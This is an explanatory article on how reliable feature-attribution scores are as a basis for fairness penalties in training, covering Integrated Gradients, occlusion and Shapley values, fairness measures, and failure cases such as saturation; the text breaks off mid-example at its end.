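# How reliable are feature-attribution scores as a basis for fairness constraints?

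## What is a feature attribution, and what counts as a fair model?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input to a machine-learning model, that splits a single prediction among those inputs. Researchers devised attributions to explain models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks. Some have since used them in training, penalising a model whenever a word for a religion or a column for gender gets a large share of a prediction, in the hope that the finished model will treat groups more fairly. Whether this can work depends on what the numbers measure and what "fair" means, and researchers define both in several ways.

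A toxicity classifier is a model that reads an online comment and returns the probability that it is rude or abusive. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained one on about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, of which human raters had marked just under a tenth as toxic. The model gave "I am gay" a toxicity of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report a similar gap for another classifier, which gave "Some people are gay" 98% and "Some people are straight" 2%. The likely cause is the training data, where words like "gay" appear comparatively often in comments that raters call toxic, so a model can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

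An attribution adds information about which part of the input moved the prediction. When Liu and Avci applied a method called Integrated Gradients to "I am gay", it assigned most of the score to the last word. A reader can see this without having to think of the matching sentence about straight people and run it too. The result doesn't explain why the word carries such weight, or show whether comments by gay people fare worse in general. Liu and Avci then retrained the classifier with a loss that pushes attributions to identity words towards zero, after which the two sentences scored 0.141 and 0.144.

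### Five ways to score a feature

Here $f$ is the model's output and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is the input. In a table of loan applicants, the $x_i$ are the columns. A text model turns each word into a vector of numbers called an embedding. A word's attribution score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its vector.

The simplest score is the **gradient**, the slope of the output with respect to one input:

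$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

It is the rate at which the prediction would change if that input moved a tiny amount and the rest stayed put. Multiplying the slope by the input's own value gives **gradient times input**:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between the gradient and gradient times input with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the prediction if it goes into the second investment. If the person has 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so the first investment accounts for most of the total. Gradient times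 input therefore better explains the current prediction, but the gradient is the better guide to what to change.

A more direct way to learn what a feature does is to take it out and run the model again. Few models accept an input with a hole in it, so something has to stand in for the missing feature. That something comes from the **baseline input** $x'$, a reference input that represents absence: a black image for a vision model, say, or vectors of zeros in place of the word embeddings. **Occlusion** swaps in the baseline value for one feature and records the drop in output:

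$$f(x) - f(x_1, \dots, x'_i, \dots, x_n)$$

**Integrated Gradients** came from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who wanted to cure a fault in plain gradients. Imagine a model whose output rises with $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays flat at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy is to add up the slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

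$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Software approximates the integral by averaging the slope at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough, and Liu and Avci used 50.

The last method borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the name **SHAP** to attributions that treat features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ the set of all $n$ features. The score of feature $i$ is

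$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is how much feature $i$ contributes when it is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$. So the score is the feature's average contribution when features are added one at a time in random order. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so practical versions use a sample of them.

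The formula doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected prediction given the features in $S$. A simpler variant, which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls baseline Shapley, gives every absent feature its baseline value.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both satisfy **completeness**, which means the scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline to the input.

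$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

(In Lundberg and Lee's version, the average prediction replaces $f(x')$.) Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but that sum depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, whereas Liu and Avci describe one at which the model is uncertain. If a blank comment scored 0, the scores for the three words of "I am gay" would add up to 0.915; if it scored 0.5, they would add up to 0.415. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that no one could type a blank comment made of zero vectors. They defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero is the natural limit of unimportance.

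### One function, five methods

The methods can give different attributions even for a function of two inputs. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, with the input at (2, 3) and the baseline at (0, 0). The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 6 at the input.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 | Change in output per unit of a small change in the feature |
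| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 | That slope times the feature's value |
| Occlusion | 6 | 6 | 12 | Output lost when this feature alone falls to 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 | Share of the rise when both features grow together from 0 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 6 | Average gain from adding the feature, over both orders |

The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is 3, and the slope with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, which is 2. Multiplying each slope by its input gives 6 and 6. Occlusion gives the same scores, because setting either feature to zero reduces the product from 6 to 0. The scores therefore add up to twice the output. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the slope with respect to $x_1$ rises steadily from 0 to 3. Its average is 1.5, and multiplying that by 2 gives 3. For the Shapley value, $x_1$ contributes nothing if it is added first, because $x_2$ is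 still zero, and 6 if it is added second, so its average contribution is also 3.

All of these answers are correct. The gradient ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$ and the other four methods score them equally, because a slope at one point and a share of a total are different quantities. The baseline matters as much as the method. With a baseline of (2, 0), both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give (0, 6), since $x_1$ is the same in the baseline and the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the same product at (1, 1) to argue that studies should always report the baseline with the scores.

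The match between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value depends partly on the choice of function. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley agree on any sum of smooth one-feature functions and on simple products. The two methods can disagree on the minimum of two features, $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$. For an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who came up with this example, concede that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective".

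Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give the same attributions when the model is linear, so disagreements between these methods come from curvature and from features that act together. In simulations with small neural networks, Feng and colleagues found modest gaps between Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley. But Sarpong and Commey cite a wider comparison by Krishna and colleagues, covering six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Anyone who builds a fairness constraint on feature attributions has therefore chosen a method and baseline, and a different choice would constrain the model differently.

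### Measures of fairness

Fairness has competing definitions too. Suppose a bank's model decides on 100 loan applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 applicants would repay; in group B, 40 would. (The figures are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, model approves | 45 | 30 |
| Would repay, model refuses | 15 | 10 |
| Would default, model approves | 5 | 20 |
| Would default, model refuses | 35 | 40 |
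| **Approval rate** | 50% | 50% |
| **True positive rate** | 45 of 60 = 75% | 30 of 40 = 75% |
| **False positive rate** | 5 of 40 = 12.5% | 20 of 60 = 33.3% |

**Demographic parity** requires the groups to receive favourable predictions at equal rates. If $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $A$ is the group, $P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = a)$ must be the same for every $a$. This model meets that requirement. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) quotes a looser standard from American employment practice, the "four-fifths rule", which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. Group B's approvals could fall as low as 40 without the bank breaking this rule.

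**Equalised odds** takes into account what actually happens, $Y$. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, require $P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = a, Y = y)$ to be the same for every group, both among people who would repay (equal true positive rates) and among people who would not (equal false positive rates). The bank's model fails because it approves a third of group B's future defaulters and an eighth of group A's. Researchers usually report the size of such a failure. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, add up each group's distance from the average rate. For two groups, this sum equals the gap between their rates, which is 20.8 percentage points here.

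Now suppose the bank has a model that never errs. It approves 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, which satisfies equalised odds exactly but violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues criticise demographic parity for this reason, and because a lender can meet it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review the known result that Hardt and colleagues' own criterion, equalised odds, cannot hold together with both demographic parity and calibration (scores that mean the same thing in every group) when the groups' underlying rates differ.

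Both measures need a whole population. **Individual unfairness** needs one input. Swap the group that the input names for another and see how far the prediction moves. Wang and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \Big|\, f_{\hat y}(x) - \frac{1}{|G| - 1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{\hat y}\big(x^{(g')}\big) \Big|$$

where $f_{\hat y}$ is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the original text, $G$ is the set of groups, $g$ is the group that the text names, and $x^{(g')}$ is the text with group $g'$ written in. With "straight" as the only alternative, "I am gay" has an individual unfairness of 0.915 − 0.085 = 0.83, on a scale that stops at 1. Garg and colleagues use a close cousin that averages the absolute gaps one by one. The detail can matter. If one swap raises the probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, Wang and colleagues' formula returns 0 and Garg and colleagues'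 returns 0.3.

Some swaps ought to change the prediction. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", a common insult online, and "That's so straight", which is not one. They also show that a model can fully satisfy either the swap test or equalised odds and still fail the other. If two identity words always appear in different kinds of sentence, a model can classify every real sentence correctly and still go wrong when the words are swapped. A model can also give the same output for every swapped pair but be accurate only on the sentences in which one group normally appears.

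### Attribute, feature and proxy

All of these measures refer to a **protected attribute**, which is a person's membership of a group defined by race, gender, religion, age or the like. People have protected attributes whether or not a model receives them as input. A **protected feature** is an input that explicitly identifies one, such as a gender column or the word "gay". A **proxy** is any other input that correlates with the attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) gives height and zip code as examples, and adds that even sensible predictors such as study time or past health care can depend on protected attributes.

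The distinction matters because an attribution attaches to a feature, while demographic parity and equalised odds concern the attribute. The simplest policy on protected features is to delete them, which *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) calls "fairness through unawareness". In an example from *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), an employer removes gender and ethnicity from résumés, but a model could still recover much of both from the applicant's address. Text also contains proxies, as in Garg and colleagues' pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where the last word still reveals the religion after the first is masked.

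### From a low score to fair treatment

The case for penalising attributions has two steps. The first is that a low score on a protected feature means the model relies on it little, and the second is that a model that relies on it little treats the groups fairly. Reliance here means how far the output depends on the feature. The first step therefore requires **faithfulness**, the degree to which a score reflects what the model computes rather than what looks plausible to people. Researchers can easily skip this step by accident. Wang and colleagues, for instance, call the attribution on an identity word its "sensitive token reliance", although they also review evidence that attributions can be unfaithful and that developers can train a model to hide its use of a feature.

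The reliability of the second step depends on the measure of fairness. For individual unfairness, the step holds nearly by definition, because a model that does not distinguish between identity words must give the same output when one is swapped for another. Demographic parity and equalised odds are not guaranteed in this way, because the model can still use proxies for the protected attribute. The converse also fails for these two measures, since a model can satisfy them while using the attribute itself. Hardt and colleagues achieve equalised odds by setting a different approval threshold for each group, so their corrected model uses the protected attribute directly, and a faithful attribution would give that attribute a high score.

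## How does a training objective penalise reliance on a protected feature?

At each step of training a neural network, a program computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. It then works out how the loss would change if each of the model's weights moved slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An ordinary loss depends only on the model's predictions, so two toxicity classifiers with the same predictions have the same loss, even if one relies on insults and the other on the word "gay". An **attribution penalty** distinguishes them by adding a term to the loss that grows with the attribution given to a protected feature.

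### The penalty on identity words

Liu and Avci wrote the penalty as a squared distance. Let $a_i$ be the Integrated Gradients score of the $i$-th word in a comment and $t_i$ the score that the developer would like it to have. The penalty and the full training objective are

$$\mathcal{L}^{prior} = \sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}^{joint} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}^{prior}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

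For identity words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "queer", the target is 0. For every other word Liu and Avci set the target to the word's own current score, so that $a_i - t_i$ is zero and the word adds nothing. If $I$ is the set of identity words in the comment, the objective reduces to

$$\mathcal{L}^{joint} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} a_i^2$$

The objective squares each attribution score, so a word that pushes the prediction away from "toxic" adds as much to the penalty as one that pushes equally strongly towards it, and a score of 0.4 adds sixteen times as much as a score of 0.1.

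Suppose that "gay" gets a score of 0.8 in "I am gay" (an invented figure). The penalty is then $0.64\lambda$, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. By completeness, the three words' scores must still add up to the change in output from the baseline. If the score of "gay" drops to zero, either the predicted toxicity also drops or the scores of "I" and "am" rise to make up the difference. Both outcomes remove the penalty, but the first gives a lower cross-entropy loss whenever human raters have marked the comment as harmless.

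Liu and Avci tried values of $\lambda$ from 1 upwards in powers of ten and settled on $10^6$. At that strength, a score of 0.001 adds 1 to the loss, which is more than the cross-entropy loss of a coin-flip guess (0.69), so scores have to shrink to about 0.001 before the two terms are comparable. The average score of "gay" on the test comments was 0.272 without the penalty and 0.000 with it.

The target of 0 applies in every comment, however the word is used. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier also ignores an identity word when someone uses it as an insult, and that someone has to write the word list by hand. Replacing every identity word with a single placeholder has the same drawbacks. Liu and Avci compare this replacement to a hard ablation and their penalty to a soft one, since the penalised model can still use the word, although doing so adds a large amount to the training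 loss with $\lambda$ at a million.

### One step of training

To score a comment, the program computes slopes at 50 points between the baseline and the comment and combines them into an Integrated Gradients score for each word. It then squares the identity words' scores, adds them to the cross-entropy and differentiates the total with respect to the weights. The scores already contain slopes, so this last operation takes a gradient of a gradient. Writing $\theta$ for the weights and $\eta$ for the size of the step, the update is

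$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\Big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} + 2\lambda \sum_{i \in I} a_i \nabla_\theta a_i\Big)$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta a_i$ tells the program how each weight would have to move to change the word's score.

Embeddings are weights too, and the 50 points depend on them, so the penalty could in principle change them as well. Liu and Avci prevent this by treating the interpolated embeddings as constants. They argue that differentiating through the interpolation would break the axioms that Integrated Gradients satisfies, and that the second derivatives for the embedding matrix are slow to compute. The speed argument is clear, but the argument from axioms is harder to follow, because properties such as completeness concern the value of a score and hold whatever the weights are. A better reason might be that Integrated Gradients multiplies slopes by the word's distance from the baseline,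 so a penalty that could change embeddings could bring a score to zero by moving the word's embedding onto the baseline, which amounts to deleting the word.

The embeddings still move a little, because cross-entropy keeps updating them as the rest of the network changes. In the unpenalised model, the nearest neighbours of "gay" were swear words. After training with the penalty, the word's nearest neighbour was the padding token that fills out short comments, which is also close to deleting the word.

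Training with the penalty is slow. Liu and Avci's model, a small convolutional network that read at most 100 words, took 1 minute to train on one graphics processor with cross-entropy alone and 30 minutes with the penalty. Cutting the 50 points to 10 reduced this to 6 minutes. Both timings imply that each point adds about half a minute, so the points account for nearly all of the training time. But 10 is below the usual minimum of 20, so the faster run uses a cruder score. Developers can also save time by training a finished classifier with the penalty for a few more passes through the data. Liu and Avci found that after two passes, such a model performed only slightly worse than one trained with the penalty throughout.

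### From "right reasons" to hate speech

The idea of correcting a model through its explanations came to neural networks from work that was not about fairness. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start from a medical model that Caruana and colleagues had described. It had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk, because the asthma patients in its data had received better care. Testing on more data from the same hospitals would not expose the mistake. Ross and colleagues therefore let an expert mark the inputs that ought not to matter, and penalise the model's gradient at those inputs:

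$$\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2$$

$A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should be irrelevant in example $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The penalty shrinks only the irrelevant gradients, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

In one test, Ross and colleagues used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When they penalised gradients on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on unaltered digits. So a penalty on attributions can change what a network uses, at least when the marked inputs contain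 all of the misleading information. Identity words rarely contain all of it, since a text or table usually has proxies as well.

Ross and colleagues stated the method's underlying assumption that changing a model's explanations should change its behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. They mentioned fairness only as a possible future use. Two years later, Liu and Avci applied the method to fairness, replacing the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients because they considered plain gradients inaccurate explanations.

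In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) applied the penalty to BERT, a much larger pretrained language model, using posts from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They picked 25 group identifiers from the words that a simple linear classifier weighted most heavily, and added $\alpha \sum_w \phi(w)^2$ to the loss. Here $\phi(w)$ is an occlusion score, which measures how far the model's score for "hate" falls relative to its score for "non-hate" when the word $w$ is masked.

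The second version, Sampling and Occlusion, addresses the problem of context by using a language model to generate several alternatives for the words around the identifier. $\phi(w)$ is the average effect of masking the identifier across all of them. An identifier can then affect a prediction in combination with particular neighbouring words without being penalised. For example, if "black" raises the hate score by 1 in half of the sampled contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero and it adds no penalty. Plain occlusion would penalise it in every comment. How well this works depends on whether the sampled contexts resemble what people write.

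### Other scores in the same formula

Wang and colleagues use the general form

$$L = L_{task} + \alpha L_{debias}$$

where $L_{debias}$ is the average attribution on the identity words in a text. They train models with several different scores in that position, and other researchers have added more.

| Score in the penalty | What training pushes towards zero | Main extra work at each step |
|---|---|---|
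| Gradient | Slope of the output at the identity word | One gradient of a gradient |
| Gradient times input | That slope times the word's embedding | One gradient of a gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | Average slope along the line from the baseline, times the distance | A gradient of a gradient at every point on the line |
| Attention | Weight that the model gives the word when it combines words | Very little, since the model computes these weights anyway |
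| Occlusion | Change in output when the word is masked | One more run of the model |

Gradient methods produce a number for each coordinate of a word's embedding, and these numbers have to be combined. Liu and Avci add them up and square the total. Wang and colleagues instead penalise the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). If a word had just two coordinates, with scores of 0.3 and −0.3, Liu and Avci's penalty would be zero, while the L1 norm would be 0.6 and the L2 norm 0.42. With Integrated Gradients, there is a good argument for letting the numbers cancel, because their sum is the word's share of the change in output. A sum of plain gradients doesn't have that meaning, so a norm is safer there.

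Wang and colleagues also simplify occlusion by masking all the identity words at once, which can reveal effects that masking them one at a time would miss. Suppose a comment mentions both Muslims and Jews, and either word alone is enough to produce the model's full response. Masking one changes nothing because the other is still there, but masking both changes the prediction. Masking the words together can also hide effects, because two words that push the prediction equally hard in opposite directions cancel out.

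*Beyond Debiasing* (Blunk, Penzel and colleagues, 2023) extends the formula to features that a developer wants the model to use more, by subtracting their scores from the loss instead of adding them. Two of the scores used in the paper measure how much the prediction still depends statistically on the feature once the true label is known. If the feature is a protected attribute, a score of zero is equivalent to equalised odds. Adding such a score to the loss therefore penalises departures from equalised odds directly, but the developer must know the protected attribute of everyone in the training data.

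The most recent version applies the penalty to the model's internal activations. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, look for a direction $v$ in the activations $z$ of one of a network's layers that corresponds to a concept, for instance by comparing average activations with and without the concept. They then penalise $\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z, v)^2\big]$, where $\nu$ is the attribution of the output to that direction. They use the example of a résumé screener that may register an applicant's gender but must not base its score on it. A penalty on the concept could in principle cover clues to gender that no word list contains. The résumé screener serves only to illustrate the method, and they tested this kind of penalty on bird photographs, chest X-rays and flattery of users by language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.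 They also warn that training against an internal direction can move the concept elsewhere, so that the original direction no longer measures it.

### Which scores can training use?

A score can go into a loss only if it is differentiable with respect to the weights and fast enough to recompute at every step. LIME, a popular method, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. It took Ross and colleagues 2.59 seconds for each newsgroup post, while a gradient took 0.0005 seconds. At LIME's speed, a single pass through Liu and Avci's 96,000 comments would take almost three days.

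Wang and colleagues left out KernelSHAP, DeepLift and DecompX because they are "not easily differentiable". KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model with many random subsets of the words and fitting a regression to the results. DeepLift compares each unit's activity with its activity at the baseline and passes credit backwards by its own rules. DecompX carries each word's contribution forward through the layers. Speed does not explain all three exclusions, because on BERT, DeepLift explained a text in 0.027 seconds, about as fast as a gradient, and KernelSHAP was faster than full occlusion, which masks every word in turn. Training with this kind of method is still possible. Wang and colleagues cite work by Hickey and colleagues that used SHAP during training to reduce reliance on sensitive features.

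Integrated Gradients is differentiable but uses a lot of memory. Explaining a text with BERT took 7 gigabytes, compared with 0.6 gigabytes for a gradient, and explaining one with a 4-billion-parameter language model took about 102 gigabytes. Wang and colleagues therefore used it in training only for race bias in BERT.

These constraints can exclude the score that looks most faithful. Wang and colleagues measured how much a prediction changes when they mask the words with the highest scores, since a faithful method should pick words whose removal makes a large difference. On BERT, DecompX scored highest at 16.1, followed by occlusion at 13.2 and the better version of Integrated Gradients at 10.7. Attention scored 4.5, and the two versions of the gradient scored 4.8 and 0.8. The best-scoring method was therefore not among those used in training, although some of the lowest-scoring ones were.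 The other two omissions mattered less, since KernelSHAP scored 6.0 and DeepLift at most 4.7. Occlusion's good result deserves somewhat less weight, because occlusion masks words, as the test does.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Interpretations are Useful* that gradient penalties also require every part of the network to be twice differentiable, and that these penalties more than double the memory needed for training. Their alternative, contextual decomposition, splits each layer's output into a part that comes from the chosen features and a remainder. This happens while the model computes its prediction, so training needs only ordinary gradients.

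Rieger and colleagues compared the two approaches on photographs of skin lesions, where about half of the benign images contain a coloured patch and none of the cancerous ones do. On test images without patches, the unpenalised network had an AUC of 0.87. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random cancerous image above a random benign one.) Penalising contextual decomposition scores on the patches raised this to 0.89, and penalising gradients lowered it to 0.75. They conclude that gradient penalties impede learning here. But because they were short of memory, they trained that model on batches of 16 images and skipped a wider search for good settings, so the comparison can't show whether the gradient scores or the training conditions caused the lower AUC.

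Contextual decomposition needs a custom rule for each type of layer and may not work with networks that use attention, such as BERT, according to *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019). Occlusion has neither problem. On the Gab data, Kennedy and colleagues needed about 5 minutes for each pass with plain BERT, 12.6 with occlusion and 19.6 with Sampling and Occlusion, and memory use rose by less than a tenth. They contrast this with Liu and Avci's thirtyfold slowdown, which they attribute to taking gradients of gradients. The timings for 10 and 50 points suggest that repeating the calculation at many points matters more, since a single gradient of a gradient added only about half of the ordinary training time.

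Such shortcuts also mean developers may train on a rougher score than the one they use for analysis. Kennedy and colleagues drew 20 samples with a context of 20 words when they inspected a model, but 5 samples with a context of 5 words when they trained it.

### How strong should the penalty be?

The values of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ in these studies range from 0.002 to a million, but they are not comparable because the scores they multiply have different scales. How researchers choose the value matters more than its size.

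Liu and Avci chose the penalty strength that gave the best F1 score on held-out comments from the same source as the training data. F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances missed toxic comments against false alarms. Ross and colleagues advise against choosing the strength this way. If the held-out data share the misleading pattern, a model that stops using it may score worse, and the procedure will favour a penalty that is too weak. They recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the two parts of the loss are about equal in size, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. At much higher values, the penalty outweighed the task and the network did no better than guessing.

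Wang and colleagues chose the penalty strength $\alpha$ using a combined measure of accuracy and fairness on held-out data. For most scores they tried values from 0.01 to 100, but occlusion was so sensitive that they searched between 0.002 and 0.01. They think tuning for fairness as well as accuracy explains why their penalties reduced bias, contrary to the findings of an earlier study by Dimanov and colleagues, which tuned for accuracy. A penalty may therefore fail in a trial because $\alpha$ was badly chosen. Success also depends partly on measuring fairness directly, which the attribution scores do not do.

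### How errors in the score reach the weights

The correction for an identity word with attribution score $a_i$ is proportional to $a_i \nabla_\theta a_i$. A wrong score can therefore distort both the size of the correction, through $a_i$, and its direction, through $\nabla_\theta a_i$.

Take the size first. Let $r$ be the model's real reliance on the word and suppose that the score is $a = cr$, with $c$ constant. The penalty is then $\lambda c^2 r^2$, and a score that is half as large as it should be produces a quarter of the proper correction. If every score were too small by the same factor, this would not matter, because the developer could quadruple $\lambda$. The trouble comes when a method errs by different amounts on different words or comments, as in this invented example:

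| | Real reliance | Score | Penalty with a correct score | Actual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 0.40 | 0.04 | $0.16\lambda$ | $0.0016\lambda$ |
| Word B | 0.02 | 0.20 | $0.0004\lambda$ | $0.04\lambda$ |

The model relies on word A twenty times as much as on word B, yet word B gets a penalty twenty-five times as large. No choice of $\lambda$ fixes this. A value high enough to correct the reliance on word A will penalise word B very heavily, and the weights that produce word B's score may also help the model process other words. Accuracy then suffers because of a penalty on a feature that the model hardly used.

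Gradients can easily understate a feature's influence. Ross and colleagues note that they can be uninformatively small for inputs far from the decision boundary. When a classifier converts an internal score $z$ into a probability $p$ with the standard logistic function, the slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the slope of $z$. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. If a word has the same effect on $z$ in two comments, its gradient will therefore be about 25 times smaller in a comment that the model rates 99% likely to be toxic than in one it rates 50% likely, and a squared penalty will be more than 600 times smaller. The penalty is therefore weak on confident false alarms, which are the errors a developer would most like to correct.

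Kennedy and colleagues avoid this by measuring the effect on the model's scores before they are converted into probabilities. Ross and colleagues use log probabilities, which worked best in their experiments. With two classes, however, the slope of the summed log probabilities is $1 - 2p$ times the slope of $z$, so the penalty vanishes for comments where the model gives both classes equal probability.

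The direction can be wrong even when the size is right, because training follows the gradient of the score rather than the gradient of the reliance. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive signal and output zero otherwise. Each unit has a bias, a constant that helps determine when it switches on. The slope of the internal score $z$ depends on which units are on and on the weights that connect them. A small change in a bias normally leaves this slope unchanged, so a penalty on it does not correct the biases. A penalty on the slope of $p$ does reach them, but only through the factor $p(1-p)$, which training can shrink by making the model more confident, without reducing the word's effect on $z$. Neither penalty corrects a unit that is off for the current comment, although swapping one identity word for another may switch that unit on.

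## Does a score of zero mean that the protected feature has no influence?

An attribution penalty has no further effect once the protected feature's score reaches zero. The feature may still have direct influence, meaning that the output would change if someone altered the feature and left the other inputs alone. In that case the score is wrong, and a better attribution method might avoid the error. The protected attribute may also influence the output through proxies, even when the score is exactly right.

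### A flat slope on both sides of a step

Consider a model with a single input $a$, which is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else:

$$f(a) = \sigma\big(20(a - 0.5)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The output is about 0.00005 at $a = 0$ and 0.99995 at $a = 1$. Switching the group therefore changes the prediction by 0.9999, almost the largest change possible for a probability. But the gradient at either value is only about 0.0009, because nearly all of the rise happens around $a = 0.5$, where there are no people. This flatness at the ends is usually called saturation.

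A squared-gradient penalty on this model comes to about $0.0000008\lambda$, so $\lambda$ would have to be 1.2 million before the penalty added 1 to the loss. A larger $\lambda$ isn't a real cure, because the penalty can push the wrong way. Replace the 20 with a general steepness $k$:

| Steepness $k$ | Gradient at $a = 0$ or $a = 1$ | Change in output when $a$ switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
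| 3 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 |

Once the steepness $k$ exceeds about 3.1, increasing it further shrinks the gradient at both ends of the step. A model at $k = 10$ can therefore cut its penalty nearly to zero by moving to $k = 20$, even though it then separates the groups more sharply.

Decision trees are the extreme case because a tree's output is constant within each region of the input space. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, however much the tree relies on the protected feature. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) works through this example. A zero gradient rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly at the point in question, and the remaining set is as complex as before.

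Integrated Gradients does detect the step in the first example. With a baseline of 0, the protected feature gets the full 0.9999 for a person with $a = 1$, but a score of 0 for a person with $a = 0$, because that person is already at the baseline. Yet switching either person's group would change the model's prediction by the same amount.

One defence of such zeros is that a feature at its average value does not help to explain why a prediction departs from the average (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019, *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*). This is correct when the goal is to explain a departure from a reference, but a fairness constraint is meant to limit what would happen if the feature changed.

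The baseline also affects how strong the penalty is. Suppose that group 1 makes up 10% of the training data. With a baseline of 0, the average squared score is about 0.1, and with a baseline of 1 it is about 0.9. An arbitrary choice of which group to code as zero therefore changes the penalty ninefold. Averaging over baselines drawn from the data is better, since it gives members of group 1 a score of about 0.9 and everyone else about −0.1, so nobody gets zero. Running the model again with $a$ switched is simpler still and finds a change of 0.9999 for everyone. Saturation and a badly chosen baseline are thus problems that a better score can solve. (Text classifiers mostly avoid the second one, because real words do not normally have all-zero embeddings.)

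### Two effects that cancel

Averaging slopes can itself produce a misleading zero. Add a second input $x$, equal to 1 for loan applicants who have a guarantor and 0 for those who do not, and let the probability of approval be

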